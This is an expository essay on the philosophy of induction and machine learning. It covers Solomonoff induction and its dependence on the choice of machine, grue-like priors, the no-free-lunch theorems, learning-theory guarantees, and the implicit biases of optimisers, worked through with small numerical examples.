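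Norton argues separately that probabilities cannot represent having no evidence. If there are 1,000 possible outcomes and we favour none, each gets a probability of about 0.001. We must then be 99.9% sure that any given outcome will not occur, although we began with no evidence against it. Some Bayesians respond by representing ignorance with a set of probability functions. Norton thinks that they then give up the claim that degrees of support are probabilities.

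Subjective Bayesians can accept most of this, since they never expected logic to supply a prior. Lopez-Wild's *Testing for Priors* describes their view as requiring only coherence. A detective may simply think Boston more likely than New York, and if she divides a Boston hideout into two, she can divide its probability as well. Norton grants that a subjective prior escapes his result, but he objects that her probabilities now mix evidence with opinion, and that any formula for separating the two would face the incompleteness result again. This is a serious objection to using probabilities to measure how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, but not to using them to describe what a learner expects, because her opinions influence her expectations as much as her evidence does.

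Bayesians can also write Norton's background facts into the prior, for example by giving probability 0 to every law of fall that depends on the unit of time. Norton agrees that this works but calls it superfluous, since the facts already support the inference without it. He is right about Galileo's case, because only one law is left. Curie's case supports him less, because her principle has exceptions. Judging how confident she should have been requires some way to weigh them, and a probability based on how often substances have several crystal forms would help. Norton could accept that probability too if facts about crystals supported it.

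Someone could still try to stop the confederate by fixing one language for all inquiries and deriving the prior from it, as proposals based on the length of computer programs do. Norton replies that choosing a language already favours some propositions over others, so the choice itself would need inductive support from outside the calculus.

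## Solomonoff induction and the choice of programming language

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a single prior for every prediction problem. He treated data as a string of symbols, such as zeros and ones, and gave a string a higher probability if short computer programs can print it. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) suggest that this arguably solves the problem of formalising optimal induction. If "all emeralds are green" takes a shorter program than "all emeralds are grue", the prior would also give the missing reason to expect green. But a program's length depends on the programming language, and Norton objected that choosing a language already favours some hypotheses.

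### Adding up programs

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that carries out one fixed procedure. A universal machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its input begins with a description of that machine, so choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing a programming language. Solomonoff's theory, as Leonid Levin made it rigorous around 1970, uses a universal machine U that reads its program bit by bit and cannot change what it has already printed.

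A program for a string x is an input that makes U print x, perhaps followed by more. It counts only if no shorter initial part of it already does so. If L(p) is the length of program p in bits, the Solomonoff prior of x is

M(x) = Σ 2^−L(p), summed over all programs p for x.

If just three programs printed x, with lengths of 3, 5 and 5 bits, M(x) would be 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32 = 3/16. This is also the probability that U prints x when we choose its input by tossing a fair coin. A particular 10-bit program comes up once in 1,024 attempts on average, and an 11-bit program half as often, so shorter programs contribute more to the sum. Inputs of the same length are equally likely. A uniform prior over emerald colours made learning impossible, but this prior is uniform over programs, and the machine turns it into very uneven probabilities for the outputs.

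After seeing x, the learner assigns probability M(x1)/M(x) to the next bit being 1. (Some programs print x and then nothing more, so M(x0) and M(x1) can add up to less than M(x), which rescaling corrects.) In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) gives the example of a string that starts with ten zeros. His Python program for endless zeros has two lines, and his program for ten zeros followed by ones has six. If 0 stands for green and 1 for blue, the prior seems to favour green emeralds.

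### The bound on errors

Suppose a program of L bits prints the endless sequence that the learner is observing. That program alone keeps M at or above 2^−L for every initial stretch of the sequence. The product of the probabilities she gave to the bits that appeared is at least M, so it never falls below 2^−L either. Each time she gives the actual next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, the product at least halves, so this can happen at most L times, however many bits she predicts.

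Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, states a bound for sources that involve chance. Let μ be the true source, a computable rule for the probability of each next bit, and let K(μ) be the length of its shortest description. Measure the learner's error at step t by hₜ, the sum over both possible bits of (√M(bit | past) − √μ(bit | past))². Then, up to an additive constant, the expected total error satisfies

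Σ E[hₜ] ≤ K(μ) ln 2.

So the total is finite for every computable source, even though the learner does not know which source she faces. She can also become nearly certain that all emeralds are green, whereas a learner with the colour prior always assigns probability 0 to an endless run of greens.

The bound limits the total error but not when it occurs. Hutter shows that after n black ravens, the probability that the next is a different colour is 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints n. Since 2²⁰ has a short description, the learner gives a different colour a higher probability after 1,048,576 ravens than after most nearby numbers. Hutter finds this odd but not absurd, and mentions the software problems people anticipated for 1 January 2000. Even an ordinary machine therefore gives extra weight to a grue-like switch at a round number.

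Nobody can compute M. To find it, we would have to know which programs print x, and no general method can identify the ones that run for ever without doing so. We can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding 2^−L whenever one prints x. The total climbs towards M(x), but we never learn how close it is. The predictions are ratios of such totals, so our estimates of them may move away from the true values before approaching them.

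Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. Given any such predictor, one can compute its probabilities for the next bit and choose a bit to which it gives 1/2 or less. Repeating this step produces a computable sequence that the predictor never learns. A Solomonoff learner does learn every computable sequence, so no algorithm can produce its predictions.

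### The invariance theorem

Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program for x on machine U. According to the invariance theorem, for any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

U can simulate V, so there is a fixed piece of code, an interpreter, that we can put in front of any V program to make U print what V would have printed. The interpreter's length doesn't depend on x. A second interpreter lets V simulate U, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. The same reasoning shows that M_U(x) is at least 2^−c × M_V(x).

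Suppose c is 100 bits and the shortest programs for some string have about a million bits. The two lengths then differ by at most 0.01%, but a difference of 100 bits still changes the probability by a factor of about 10³⁰, because probabilities depend on the difference between the lengths, not on their ratio. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, adds that if we fix two machines and let the string grow, their complexities per bit converge, but if we fix the string first, we can find two machines that disagree about its complexity by as much as we like.

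### A machine that favours grue

Let N be the number of emeralds observed before t. On an ordinary machine U, a program for the grue sequence has to specify where the switch from green to blue occurs, so suppose it takes 120 bits and the program for the green sequence takes 100. A second machine V runs every program as U does, but swaps green and blue in its output after the Nth emerald. The 100-bit program that prints only greens on U therefore prints N greens and then only blues on V, while the 120-bit program that prints the grue sequence on U prints only greens on V.

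| | Shortest program on U | Shortest program on V |
|---|---|---|
| All green | 100 bits | 120 bits |
| All grue | 120 bits | 100 bits |

V is also universal, because flipping the later bits of every sequence that a machine can print gives the same set of sequences. If we count only the shortest program for each rule, the prior odds under V are 2²⁰ to 1 in favour of grue, or about a million to one. Under both rules, the first N observations are certain to be green, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and no observation before t changes the odds.

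The reversal also holds for the whole prior. V gives N greens followed by a blue the same probability that U gives N + 1 greens. After N greens, a learner using V therefore gives blue the probability that a learner using U gives green. The two learners have the same data, updating rule and formula for the prior, and differ only in their machine. Just as green and grue can each be defined in terms of the other, users of V can describe U as the machine that reverses the later bits. Neth calls machines like V "gruesome".

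Defenders of the theory can reply that the constant stays fixed as the data grow. If all emeralds are green, the learner using V assigns the actual next colour a probability of 1/2 or less at most 120 times, compared with at most 100 for the learner using U, and the first green emerald after t refutes this grue hypothesis for both. The fixed constant limits how much the choice of any one machine can harm prediction, but not how late the harm can occur. A machine that reverses its output after the trillionth bit needs only a little extra code, because "a trillion" has a short description.

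Hutter also argues that natural machines have interpreters of reasonable length. He counts 100 as a reasonable length, and perhaps even 2³⁰. By that standard 20 bits is tiny, yet changing the length of each program by 20 bits turned million-to-one odds on green into million-to-one odds on grue. He concedes that predictions for short strings can be arbitrary, and suggests putting all our scientific knowledge in front of the data to make one long string. This helps against machines that reverse their output early, but not against one that reverses it just after the combined record ends, because all that knowledge also dates from before t.

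The defence therefore depends on what counts as a "natural" machine. Programmers would agree that V is strange, but perhaps only because of the languages they are used to. If so, the appeal to natural machines is close to Goodman's appeal to entrenched predicates. Neth notes that Rathmanner and Hutter looked into whether some machines are more natural than others but reached no firm conclusion.

### Whether simplicity does the work

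In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2016) rejects the argument that the bound on errors justifies Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. According to that argument, Solomonoff's predictors favour compressible data and are reliable, so a preference for simplicity leads to the truth. But we can also write the same predictors as Bayesian mixtures over all effective sources, meaning those whose probabilities an algorithm can approximate from below. A Bayesian mixture is reliable whenever it includes the true source. The argument therefore assumes that the source is effective and then derives reliability under that same assumption.

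In the 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg attributes Solomonoff induction's reliability to every source in the class having some positive weight. Program lengths are only one way of writing the weights, and choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing a computable set of them. If that is right, choosing a machine means choosing a prior, including its preference for green or grue, so the machine is not a neutral measure of simplicity.

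Solomonoff thought his method could serve as a "gold standard" for practical methods to approximate. Sterkenburg replies that any computable method counts as an approximation if we pick a suitable machine and suitable limits on running time, so the standard doesn't rule out any computable method. He also doubts that Solomonoff induction can complete an explanation of why neural networks with a bias towards simple functions generalise well.

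### Neth's dilemma

Critics of Solomonoff induction have two main complaints: the prior depends on the machine, and nobody can compute it. Defenders usually answer the first by saying that all Solomonoff priors give probability 0 to the same events, so Blackwell and Dubins's theorem on convergence of opinion applies. Their usual answer to the second is that we can compute approximations, for example by stopping the search for programs after a fixed time.

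Neth argues that they cannot give both answers. Putnam's construction shows that every computable prior gives probability 0 to some computable sequence, and two approximations may exclude different sequences. The uniform prior, for instance, gives an endless sequence of zeros probability 0, while other computable priors give it a positive probability. The convergence theorem does not cover priors that differ in this way. Neth cites a 2018 result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that at least one of the two learners must then give a positive probability to the two of them moving towards maximal disagreement as they see the same evidence. We could admit only approximations that exclude the same sequences, but that would assume more about the world than that it is computable.

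Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold a prior it cannot compute, so he questions the defence that someone can hold the true Solomonoff prior and use approximations only for calculation. The correspondence between predictions and priors supports him, because if an algorithm produces all of someone's predictions, the prior that matches them is also computable and so is not Solomonoff's.

### Simplicity tied to measurement

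Scientists face the same difficulty when they try to count a theory's assumptions. Scorzato (2025) points out in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman’s new riddle of induction* that anyone can define a symbol Ξ so that a whole theory becomes a single short assumption, Ξ = 0. He calls this dependence on language "fatal" for using program length to judge theories.

His alternative restricts the languages by what people can measure. Two formulations of a theory are equivalent only if a translation between them preserves its logic and its measurable quantities, with the same precision. The theory's epistemic complexity is the length of its assumptions in the shortest equivalent formulation, in any language. Scientists should drop a theory if a rival is no more complex and no less accurate, and clearly better in at least one respect.

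Scorzato adds a condition on direct measurement to rule out grue. A single direct measurement must give a central value inside a convex region of error, so the region cannot fall into separate pieces. Suppose a colorimeter shows that an emerald is green, but we first observed it so close to t that we cannot tell from our clock whether it was before or after. The uncertainty is one small box in terms of colour and time, but it splits in two in terms of grue, because the emerald is grue if we saw it before t and bleen if we saw it after. Grue is therefore not directly measurable with this precision. A theory about grue emeralds has to define grue in terms of colour and time, which makes its assumptions longer.

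Scorzato's proposal blocks Ξ = 0 in cases where nobody can measure Ξ directly with the required precision. It is less clear that the proposal removes the dependence on language, because a language could still use one symbol for an entire theory without changing the measurable quantities. Scorzato requires the assumptions to include everything needed to derive the results, so the rules for unpacking the symbol would count too. But the length of those rules also depends on the language they are written in.

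The asymmetry between green and grue also depends on the instrument. For Tamara, whose sensor shows directly whether a stone is grue, a reading close to t gives one connected region in terms of grue and a split one in terms of green. Scorzato holds that what we can measure is a fact about the problem, not an arbitrary choice, and most people have colorimeters rather than Tamara's sensor. Yet every test of a colorimeter so far took place before t, and would have come out the same if the instrument were going to track grue. Anyone who expects it to keep tracking green has therefore already generalised from those tests in terms of green rather than grue. Scorzato does not try to justify this generalisation. He aims to describe the choices on which scientists agree, and regards asking for a guarantee of future success as asking for a solution to Hume's problem.

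## Learning a rule on three bits: the no-free-lunch theorem

Nobody can calculate a Solomonoff learner's predictions, but some learning problems are small enough to check by hand. Suppose each input is three bits long, which gives eight possible inputs, from 000 to 111. A rule assigns yes or no to each input, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The learner has seen three examples: 110 is yes, 111 is yes and 010 is no.

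Five inputs remain unseen, so 2⁵ = 32 rules fit the examples. For each unseen input, 16 of these rules output yes and 16 output no. A learner that allows all 32 and prefers none therefore has no basis for a prediction. A fourth example would not help. If 100 turned out to be yes, 16 rules would remain, and 8 of them would output yes for 101. The uniform prior on emeralds has the same problem, but this example doesn't use probabilities.

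In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), Mitchell argued that a learner must have some bias to generalise beyond its training examples. Gordon and desJardins report that he used "bias" to mean much the same as an inductive commitment.

### Restriction and preference

We now allow only conjunctions, the kind of rule in Mitchell's example about Aldo. A conjunction can require each bit to be 1, require it to be 0, or ignore it, which gives 3³ = 27 rules. Adding the rule that always outputs no makes 28. A conjunction that outputs yes for both 110 and 111 must ignore the third bit, and it cannot require either of the first two bits to be 0. It must also require the first bit to be 1, or it would output yes for 010. The only two rules left are "the first bit is 1" and "the first and second bits are 1".

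Both rules give no for 000, 001 and 011, so the restriction to conjunctions determines the answer for three of the five unseen inputs. They give different answers for 100 and 101. A learner that prefers shorter rules picks "the first bit is 1" and predicts yes for both inputs. Find-S, which keeps the most specific rule that fits, predicts no for both.

A restriction alone can produce the same predictions. If the class contains only rules with at most one condition, "the first bit is 1" is the only rule that fits the examples. A preference alone can also produce them, if the learner admits all 256 rules but ranks conjunctions above the rest and shorter conjunctions above longer ones. After the three examples, nobody could use their answers to tell these learners apart.

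A learner restricted to conjunctions and one that only prefers them differ when the true rule is not a conjunction. Suppose the fourth example is 011, and the answer is yes. No conjunction fits all four examples, so the restricted learner has no rule left. Utgoff and Mitchell warned in 1982 that a fixed language may make a concept impossible to describe, and therefore impossible to learn. The learner with the preference can turn to the 16 other rules that fit. On each of the four remaining inputs, eight of these rules give yes and eight give no, so if the learner ranks them equally, it needs a further preference to predict anything.

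A learner that excludes the right rule in advance can notice the mistake if none of its remaining rules fits the examples. It still cannot learn the right rule, and if some examples might contain errors, it can always attribute the misfit to those. Muhlstein (2020) slightly overstates the problem in *The Relativity of Induction* by claiming that a learner that excludes hypotheses in advance can never find out that this was a mistake.

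### A grue version of the class

Take the 28 rules and reverse each one's answers on the five unseen inputs, leaving its answers on the three training inputs as they were. The reversed class also has 28 rules, and again two of them fit the examples:

| Input | Example | First bit | First and second | First bit, reversed | First and second, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, 111 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
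| 010 | no | no | no | no | no |
| 000, 001, 011 | unseen | no | no | yes | yes |
| 100, 101 | unseen | yes | no | no | yes |

Both reversed rules predict yes for 000, 001 and 011. If the learner prefers the counterpart of the shorter rule, it predicts no for 100 and 101. All five predictions have changed, although the examples and the size of the class are the same. This is Goodman's construction, with "among the training inputs" in place of "observed before t".

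The reversed class looks contrived because we built it around the examples. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a case where the contrivance is harder to see. The inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 19. The examples are 4 → 4, 8 → 8 and 11 → 11. One class contains the 361 functions a₁x + a₀, and the only one that fits the examples is f(x) = x, which gives 0 for the input 0. Another class contains the 361 functions x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, and the only one that fits is x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, which gives 9 for the same input.

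They chose the second class after looking at the examples, but they ask why it feels tailored and the first does not. Learning theorists can partly answer this by requiring the learner to choose the class before seeing the data. That rules out a class built to fit the examples, but not a learner who had the cubic class in mind all along.

### Wolpert's theorem

The computer scientist David Wolpert turned this kind of reversal into a general theorem in the 1990s, and Cullen Schaffer published a version in 1994. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) presents several forms. The simplest assumes that a fixed rule determines every answer. For any learning algorithm and any set of training inputs that leaves some inputs out, the error on the inputs left out is 1/2 when averaged over all possible rules with equal weight.

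For three bits and three training inputs, the proof only requires counting. The 256 rules fall into eight groups of 32, according to how they label the training inputs. An algorithm receives the same data from every rule in a group, so it must return the same answers. For each unseen input, 16 of the 32 rules agree with its answer and 16 disagree. Its average error on unseen inputs is therefore 1/2 within each group, and also 1/2 across all eight groups.

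Across the 32 rules, the learner who settles on "the first bit is 1" makes no mistakes on the five unseen inputs under one rule, one mistake under five, two under ten, three under ten, four under five and five under one. Every other way of answering the five inputs produces the same distribution of mistakes. The rule under which this learner gets all five wrong is the reversed version of its own.

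In the more general form, the answers can involve chance. Let D be a learning situation, which specifies how often each input comes up and how likely it is to be yes. The inputs can follow any distribution, but the theorem averages over the chances of yes by drawing each one evenly from between 0 and 1. If A(S) is the rule that algorithm A returns for a sample S, then

average over D and S of [error of A(S) on inputs outside S] = 1/2.

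This form of the theorem assumes that there are more inputs than training examples and that every error counts equally. The result may not hold for other ways of scoring errors.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. One of his examples was cross-validation, a standard method that trains several algorithms on part of the data and keeps the one that does best on the rest. On his interpretation, it has no more formal justification than "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the one that does worst.

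### What the average assumes

Bharat Rao and colleagues objected in 1995 that equal weights describe a universe where learning is impossible, so it is no surprise that no algorithm succeeds there.

Wolpert replied that anyone who prefers another weighting has to justify it. He added that if we also average over the possible weightings, as many weightings favour one algorithm as favour its rival, so the uniform weighting is the average case. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this average needs a justification too. They also question why learning situations should have a probability distribution at all. If the probabilities are somebody's opinions, a uniform prior is one opinion among many, and if they are physical chances, Wolpert needs to explain what produces them.

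They propose a weaker statement that doesn't require an average: for any algorithm that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it does badly while another such algorithm does well. In the three-bit problem, if the true rule is "the first bit is 1" with its answers reversed on the five unseen inputs, the learner who expected the plain rule gets all five wrong, and the learner with the reversed class gets them all right. The weaker statement is enough to show that every such algorithm has an inductive commitment, without weighting all situations equally.

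A textbook version by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David counts errors on all inputs, including those already seen. If the sample is no larger than half the number of inputs, every algorithm has some task on which its expected error is at least a quarter, though another algorithm would make no errors on that task. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) notes that the worst case in this proof has inputs spread evenly, which is rare in practice. When a few inputs account for most cases, a small sample can cover most of the cases the learner will see, and the original limit no longer applies. The paper replaces it with a limit that depends on how evenly the inputs are spread. This criticism does not apply to Wolpert's version, because it allows any distribution of inputs and counts only errors on unseen inputs.

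### Whether real problems are different

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) uses evidence about real data to argue against the equal weighting. If coin tosses assign the labels, the chance that some program at least k bits shorter than the list of labels can print the list is at most 2^(1−k), or about one in 500,000 for k = 20. Wolpert's average therefore consists almost entirely of problems with no pattern to find.

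To test whether real problems look like this, they trained neural networks on image and tabular datasets and used the networks' predictions to compress the labels. For the image datasets and most of the tabular ones, the compressed labels and the description of the network were together much shorter than the plain list of labels. This let them reject, with very high confidence, the hypothesis that the labels were random. They conclude that the theorems should play no part in debates about how to build models.

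Wolpert would accept the evidence, since he wrote that real problems are not uniformly distributed and that this is why some algorithms do better in practice. He asked whether anyone can justify relying on that without assuming something about future problems. Goldblum and colleagues have shown that the datasets they examined were compressible, but expecting the next dataset to be compressible too is another induction.

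Ebtekar and colleagues prove that counting possibilities doesn't help a learner choose a bias from past problems either. Suppose a learner has solved 100 three-bit problems completely, and the true rule was a conjunction every time. There are 256 possible sequences of 101 problems that begin with these 100, one for each rule the next problem might have. If the learner weights them equally, its record of conjunctions gives it no reason to expect another. So a learner needs a bias even to learn from past problems which bias to adopt.

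Ebtekar and colleagues apply the point to evolution with an imaginary population of creatures, each born with a fixed function that maps every number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Each day, all the creatures receive the same input, and those that return it unchanged survive. After days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, all survivors handle those three correctly. If the original population contained every function equally often, 1 in 19 of them survives a new input on the fourth day, the same as by chance. So Quine's appeal to natural selection works only if some functions were more common than others in the original population. They think this was the case, because simple arrangements of molecules compute some functions more readily than others. The bias would then come from a fact about the domain.

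Their own answer is to favour accessible predictors, meaning those that a short program can produce from the information the learner already has. They prove that a Solomonoff learner with access to all that information can be outperformed only by predictors that contain further information about the data. So losing to a predictor that happened to contain the answers is no reason to think the learner chose badly. But the result only compares predictors, and it does not show that any accessible predictor will do well. If the reversed rule were true, the learner with the reversed class would count as the one with the extra information.

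### Guarantees from the size of the class

Learning theory nevertheless contains guarantees that certain algorithms work, and they do not mention a prior. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain how this is possible by separating an algorithm from its model. Empirical risk minimisation takes two inputs, a sample and a hypothesis class F, and returns a rule from F that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. The theory assumes that training examples and future cases are independent draws from the same distribution D. For a finite class and n examples, the expected error of the chosen rule exceeds that of the best rule in F by at most

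√(ln|F| / 2n),

where |F| is the number of rules and ln is the natural logarithm. This holds for every D.

For the proof, let G be a rule's true error minus its share of mistakes on the sample. For a single rule fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives E[exp(ηnG)] ≤ exp(η²n/8) for every positive η. The learner chooses its rule after seeing the sample, so we need a bound on the largest G in the class. Its exponential is at most the sum of the exponentials for all the rules, which multiplies the right-hand side by |F|. Taking logarithms and dividing by ηn gives

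E[largest G] ≤ ln|F|/(ηn) + η/8,

and the right-hand side is smallest at η = √(8 ln|F|/n), where it equals √(ln|F|/2n). The chosen rule makes no more mistakes on the sample than the best rule does, so its expected true error can exceed the best rule's by no more than this.

With 28 conjunctions and three examples, the bound is about 0.75, which is useless. The effect of class size is clearer in larger problems. With 20 bits there are about 3.5 billion conjunctions, but after 10,000 examples the bound is only 0.03. For the class of all rules on 20 bits, the bound after the same number of examples is about 6, which is also useless because an error can't exceed 1.

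The guarantee seems to contradict Wolpert's theorem. Empirical risk minimisation comes within a small margin of the best rule in the class, and empirical risk maximisation, which returns the rule with the most mistakes on the examples, comes within the same margin of the worst. Yet under Wolpert's average both methods have an expected error of 1/2. Counting errors on seen inputs does not explain this, because with equally frequent 40-bit inputs and a million examples it changes the expected error by less than one in a million. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's explanation is that when the class is small enough for a tight guarantee, even its best and worst rules have expected errors close to 1/2 under Wolpert's average. Minimising mistakes can therefore come close to the best rule in the class and still do no better than guessing.

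Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that a justification for such an algorithm is relative to a model, the class of rules it chooses from. If we have reason to think the class contains a good rule, we have reason to use the algorithm with it. They connect this with Elliott Sober's criticism that Hume moved from "every induction needs some assumption" to "there is one assumption that every induction needs". A user of machine learning has to defend a particular class for a particular problem, rather than the uniformity of nature. They admit that defending the class leads back to earlier inductions, and eventually to Hume's original problem.

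### Where the guarantees leave the commitment

The formula contains the number of rules in the class but not what they predict. There are 28 conjunctions and 28 reversed counterparts, so both classes have the same guarantee. They are also equally flexible by the usual measure, the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. It is 3 for both, since reversing the answers to particular inputs does not change how many labellings a class can produce.

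Suppose the true rule is "the first bit is 1" and all eight inputs are equally likely. The best rule in the reversed class is wrong on three of them. A learner with this class would eventually find that it gets about 37.5% of the training examples wrong, and could conclude that the class is poor. The learner can discover this because later samples include the five inputs that were unseen at first. Emeralds observed before t never include any observed after it, so they are not a sample from all emeralds in the sense the theory requires. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* that assuming independent draws from one distribution already works as a kind of uniformity principle.

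He also argues that anyone who wants such guarantees must trade some fit to the data for simplicity, because the guarantees are available only when the learner limits or penalises the flexibility of its class. He says this argument does not assume that the truth is simple. For the same reason, it does not help a learner choose between the conjunctions and the reversed class, which are equally simple in his sense.

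Goldblum and colleagues use a version of the guarantee that makes the commitment easier to see. Before drawing the sample, give each rule h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error of h ≤ share of mistakes on the sample + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

If every rule in the class has weight 1/|F|, the first logarithm becomes ln|F|. A guarantee based on the size of the class therefore corresponds to equal weights inside the class and zero weight outside it. The weights need not be anybody's beliefs, since the bound is valid however we choose them, but they determine which rules get a useful bound. On 20 bits, a learner can admit every rule and give "the first bit is 1" a weight of 1/1,000. After 1,000 examples, the margin for that rule at 95% probability is 0.07. A grue-like rule with the same weight gets the same margin.

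Goldblum and colleagues recommend using weights or penalties to favour some hypotheses instead of ruling the others out. They demonstrated this by fitting a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that grew with the degree of each term. It did at least as well as a low-degree polynomial when data were scarce, and at least as well as an unpenalised high-degree one when data were plentiful. Somebody still has to decide to penalise high-degree terms more heavily.

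So these guarantees don't need a prior over what is true, but they still depend on inductive commitments. One is in the class or its weights, and another is the assumption about sampling. Even with both, the probabilities in the guarantees refer to samples not yet drawn. Sterkenburg points out that moving from those probabilities to confidence in the particular rule a learner ends up with requires a further step of reasoning.

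The guarantees also don't specify the preference that decided the predictions for 100 and 101. Both surviving conjunctions fit the three examples perfectly, and the bound for empirical risk minimisation holds however the algorithm breaks ties. The tie on three bits is between two rules, but a large neural network can have billions of solutions that make no mistakes on the training data, and which one it reaches depends on the training procedure.

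## One equation with two unknowns: a bias that comes from the optimiser

A training procedure can favour one of several solutions that fit the training data perfectly, even if nobody designed it to. Suppose a learner predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for an input (x₁, x₂), where w₁ and w₂ are weights it learns. Its only training example is the input (1, 2) with the answer 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit, including (5, 0), (1, 2) and (−1, 3). For the new input (1, 0), the prediction is w₁, so these three pairs predict 5, 1 and −1.

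The learner's loss measures how badly it fits the training data, and here it is half the squared error, ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)². An optimiser is a procedure that lowers the loss step by step. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. Because the second feature is twice as large as the first, the gradient for w₂ is always twice the gradient for w₁. Three optimisers that start with both weights at zero use this information differently:

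- Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. The second weight always moves twice as far as the first, so the weights have the form (c, 2c). They fit when c + 4c = 5, which gives (1, 2).
- Greedy coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient. That is always w₂, so it reaches (0, 2.5).
- Sign descent looks only at the sign of each gradient and changes both weights by the same amount. The weights have the form (c, c), and 3c = 5 gives (5/3, 5/3). (Its steps have to shrink, or it will keep jumping over the solution.)

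For the input (1, 0), they predict 1, 0 and about 1.67. All three have the same data, hypothesis class, loss function and starting point, and all three reach zero loss. Machine-learning researchers call a preference among equally well-fitting solutions an implicit bias when it comes from the training procedure rather than the objective.

Each answer is also the smallest solution by some measure of size, called a norm. The L2 norm is the ordinary distance from zero, the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and the max norm is the largest absolute value.

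| | Weights | L2 norm | L1 norm | Max norm | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | **2.24** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | **2.5** | 2.5 | 0 |
| Sign descent | (5/3, 5/3) | 2.36 | 3.33 | **1.67** | 1.67 |

Gradient descent moves at right angles to the line of solutions, so it meets the line at the point nearest zero. Coordinate descent changes only the second weight. Each unit of that weight adds twice as much to the prediction as a unit of the first, so the total of the two weights stays low. Sign descent keeps the weights equal, and lowering either would require raising the other.

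None of the three programs calculates a norm of its weights. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) explains that coordinate descent and sign descent are both forms of steepest descent, which takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for its size. They differ from gradient descent in how they measure that size. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) proves that, for any single training example, sign descent started from zero reaches the solution with the smallest max norm.

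### The same object in smaller units

Suppose the first feature is a length in metres, and we record it in decimetres instead. The training input becomes (10, 2), and the new input (1, 0) becomes (10, 0). The objects and the answer 5 do not change. Gradient descent now moves in the direction (10, 2) and reaches 5/104 × (10, 2), or about (0.48, 0.10). Its prediction for the new object is 10 × 0.48, or about 4.81, up from 1. Coordinate descent switches to the first weight and predicts 5 instead of 0, while sign descent's prediction rises from 1.67 to 4.17.

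Here two learners both follow the rule "start from zero and go downhill", but they disagree about an unseen object because one records lengths in metres and the other in decimetres. The speakers of green and grue disagreed about unseen emeralds in the same way, although both followed the rule "project your basic colour words". The usual objections to grue don't favour either unit. Neither is defined by reference to a time, both are well entrenched, and a length in decimetres is as natural a property as a length in metres.

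We can also get the second learner's prediction without changing the units. If we keep the metres but make gradient descent take steps 100 times as large for the first weight, it again predicts 4.81. The descriptive vocabulary and the training procedure therefore determine the prediction together, and a change in one can cancel a change in the other.

If a method works only from the numbers in this training example and returns a single pair of weights, its predictions depend on how we describe the inputs. For example, we can replace the features with u = 2x₁ − x₂/2 and v = 2x₁, from which the originals can still be recovered. The training input is still (1, 2), so the method must return the same weights. But the new input changes from (1, 0) to (2, 2), which is (1, 0) plus the training input. Since the weights give 5 on the training input, the prediction for the new input rises by exactly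 5.

Some optimisers depend much less on such choices. Natural gradient descent measures a step by how much it changes the model's output, so it takes almost the same path however we parametrise the model. *Depth Without the Magic* (Kerekes, Mészáros and Huszár, 2021) shows that it fails to generalise on some problems where ordinary gradient descent does well with the right architecture. Making an optimiser less sensitive to parametrisation can therefore remove a useful bias along with an arbitrary one.

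### When an implicit bias is a prior

Researchers often describe such biases in Bayesian terms. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a paper on financial forecasting, calls the optimiser an "implicit prior" in its subtitle. Any rule that outputs probabilities has a matching prior, but these optimisers output single numbers, so we need to say what a match would be. Three tests seem reasonable:

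1. A single distribution over the weights, fixed before the data, reproduces the algorithm's predictions on every data set.
2. The match is with the average prediction under the posterior, and not only with the prediction of the most probable weights.
3. We can state the distribution without running the algorithm.

The second test reflects how a Bayesian predicts. She averages over all the weights consistent with the data instead of picking only the likeliest. The third test excludes a prior derived from the predictions it is supposed to explain.

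Gradient descent from zero passes all three here. If each weight has an independent standard Gaussian prior (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), then w₁ + 2w₂ and 2w₁ − w₂ are independent, because the directions (1, 2) and (2, −1) are at right angles. Learning that the first quantity is 5 therefore does not change the distribution of the second, whose average stays at 0. So the average weights satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 and 2w₁ = w₂, which gives (1, 2).

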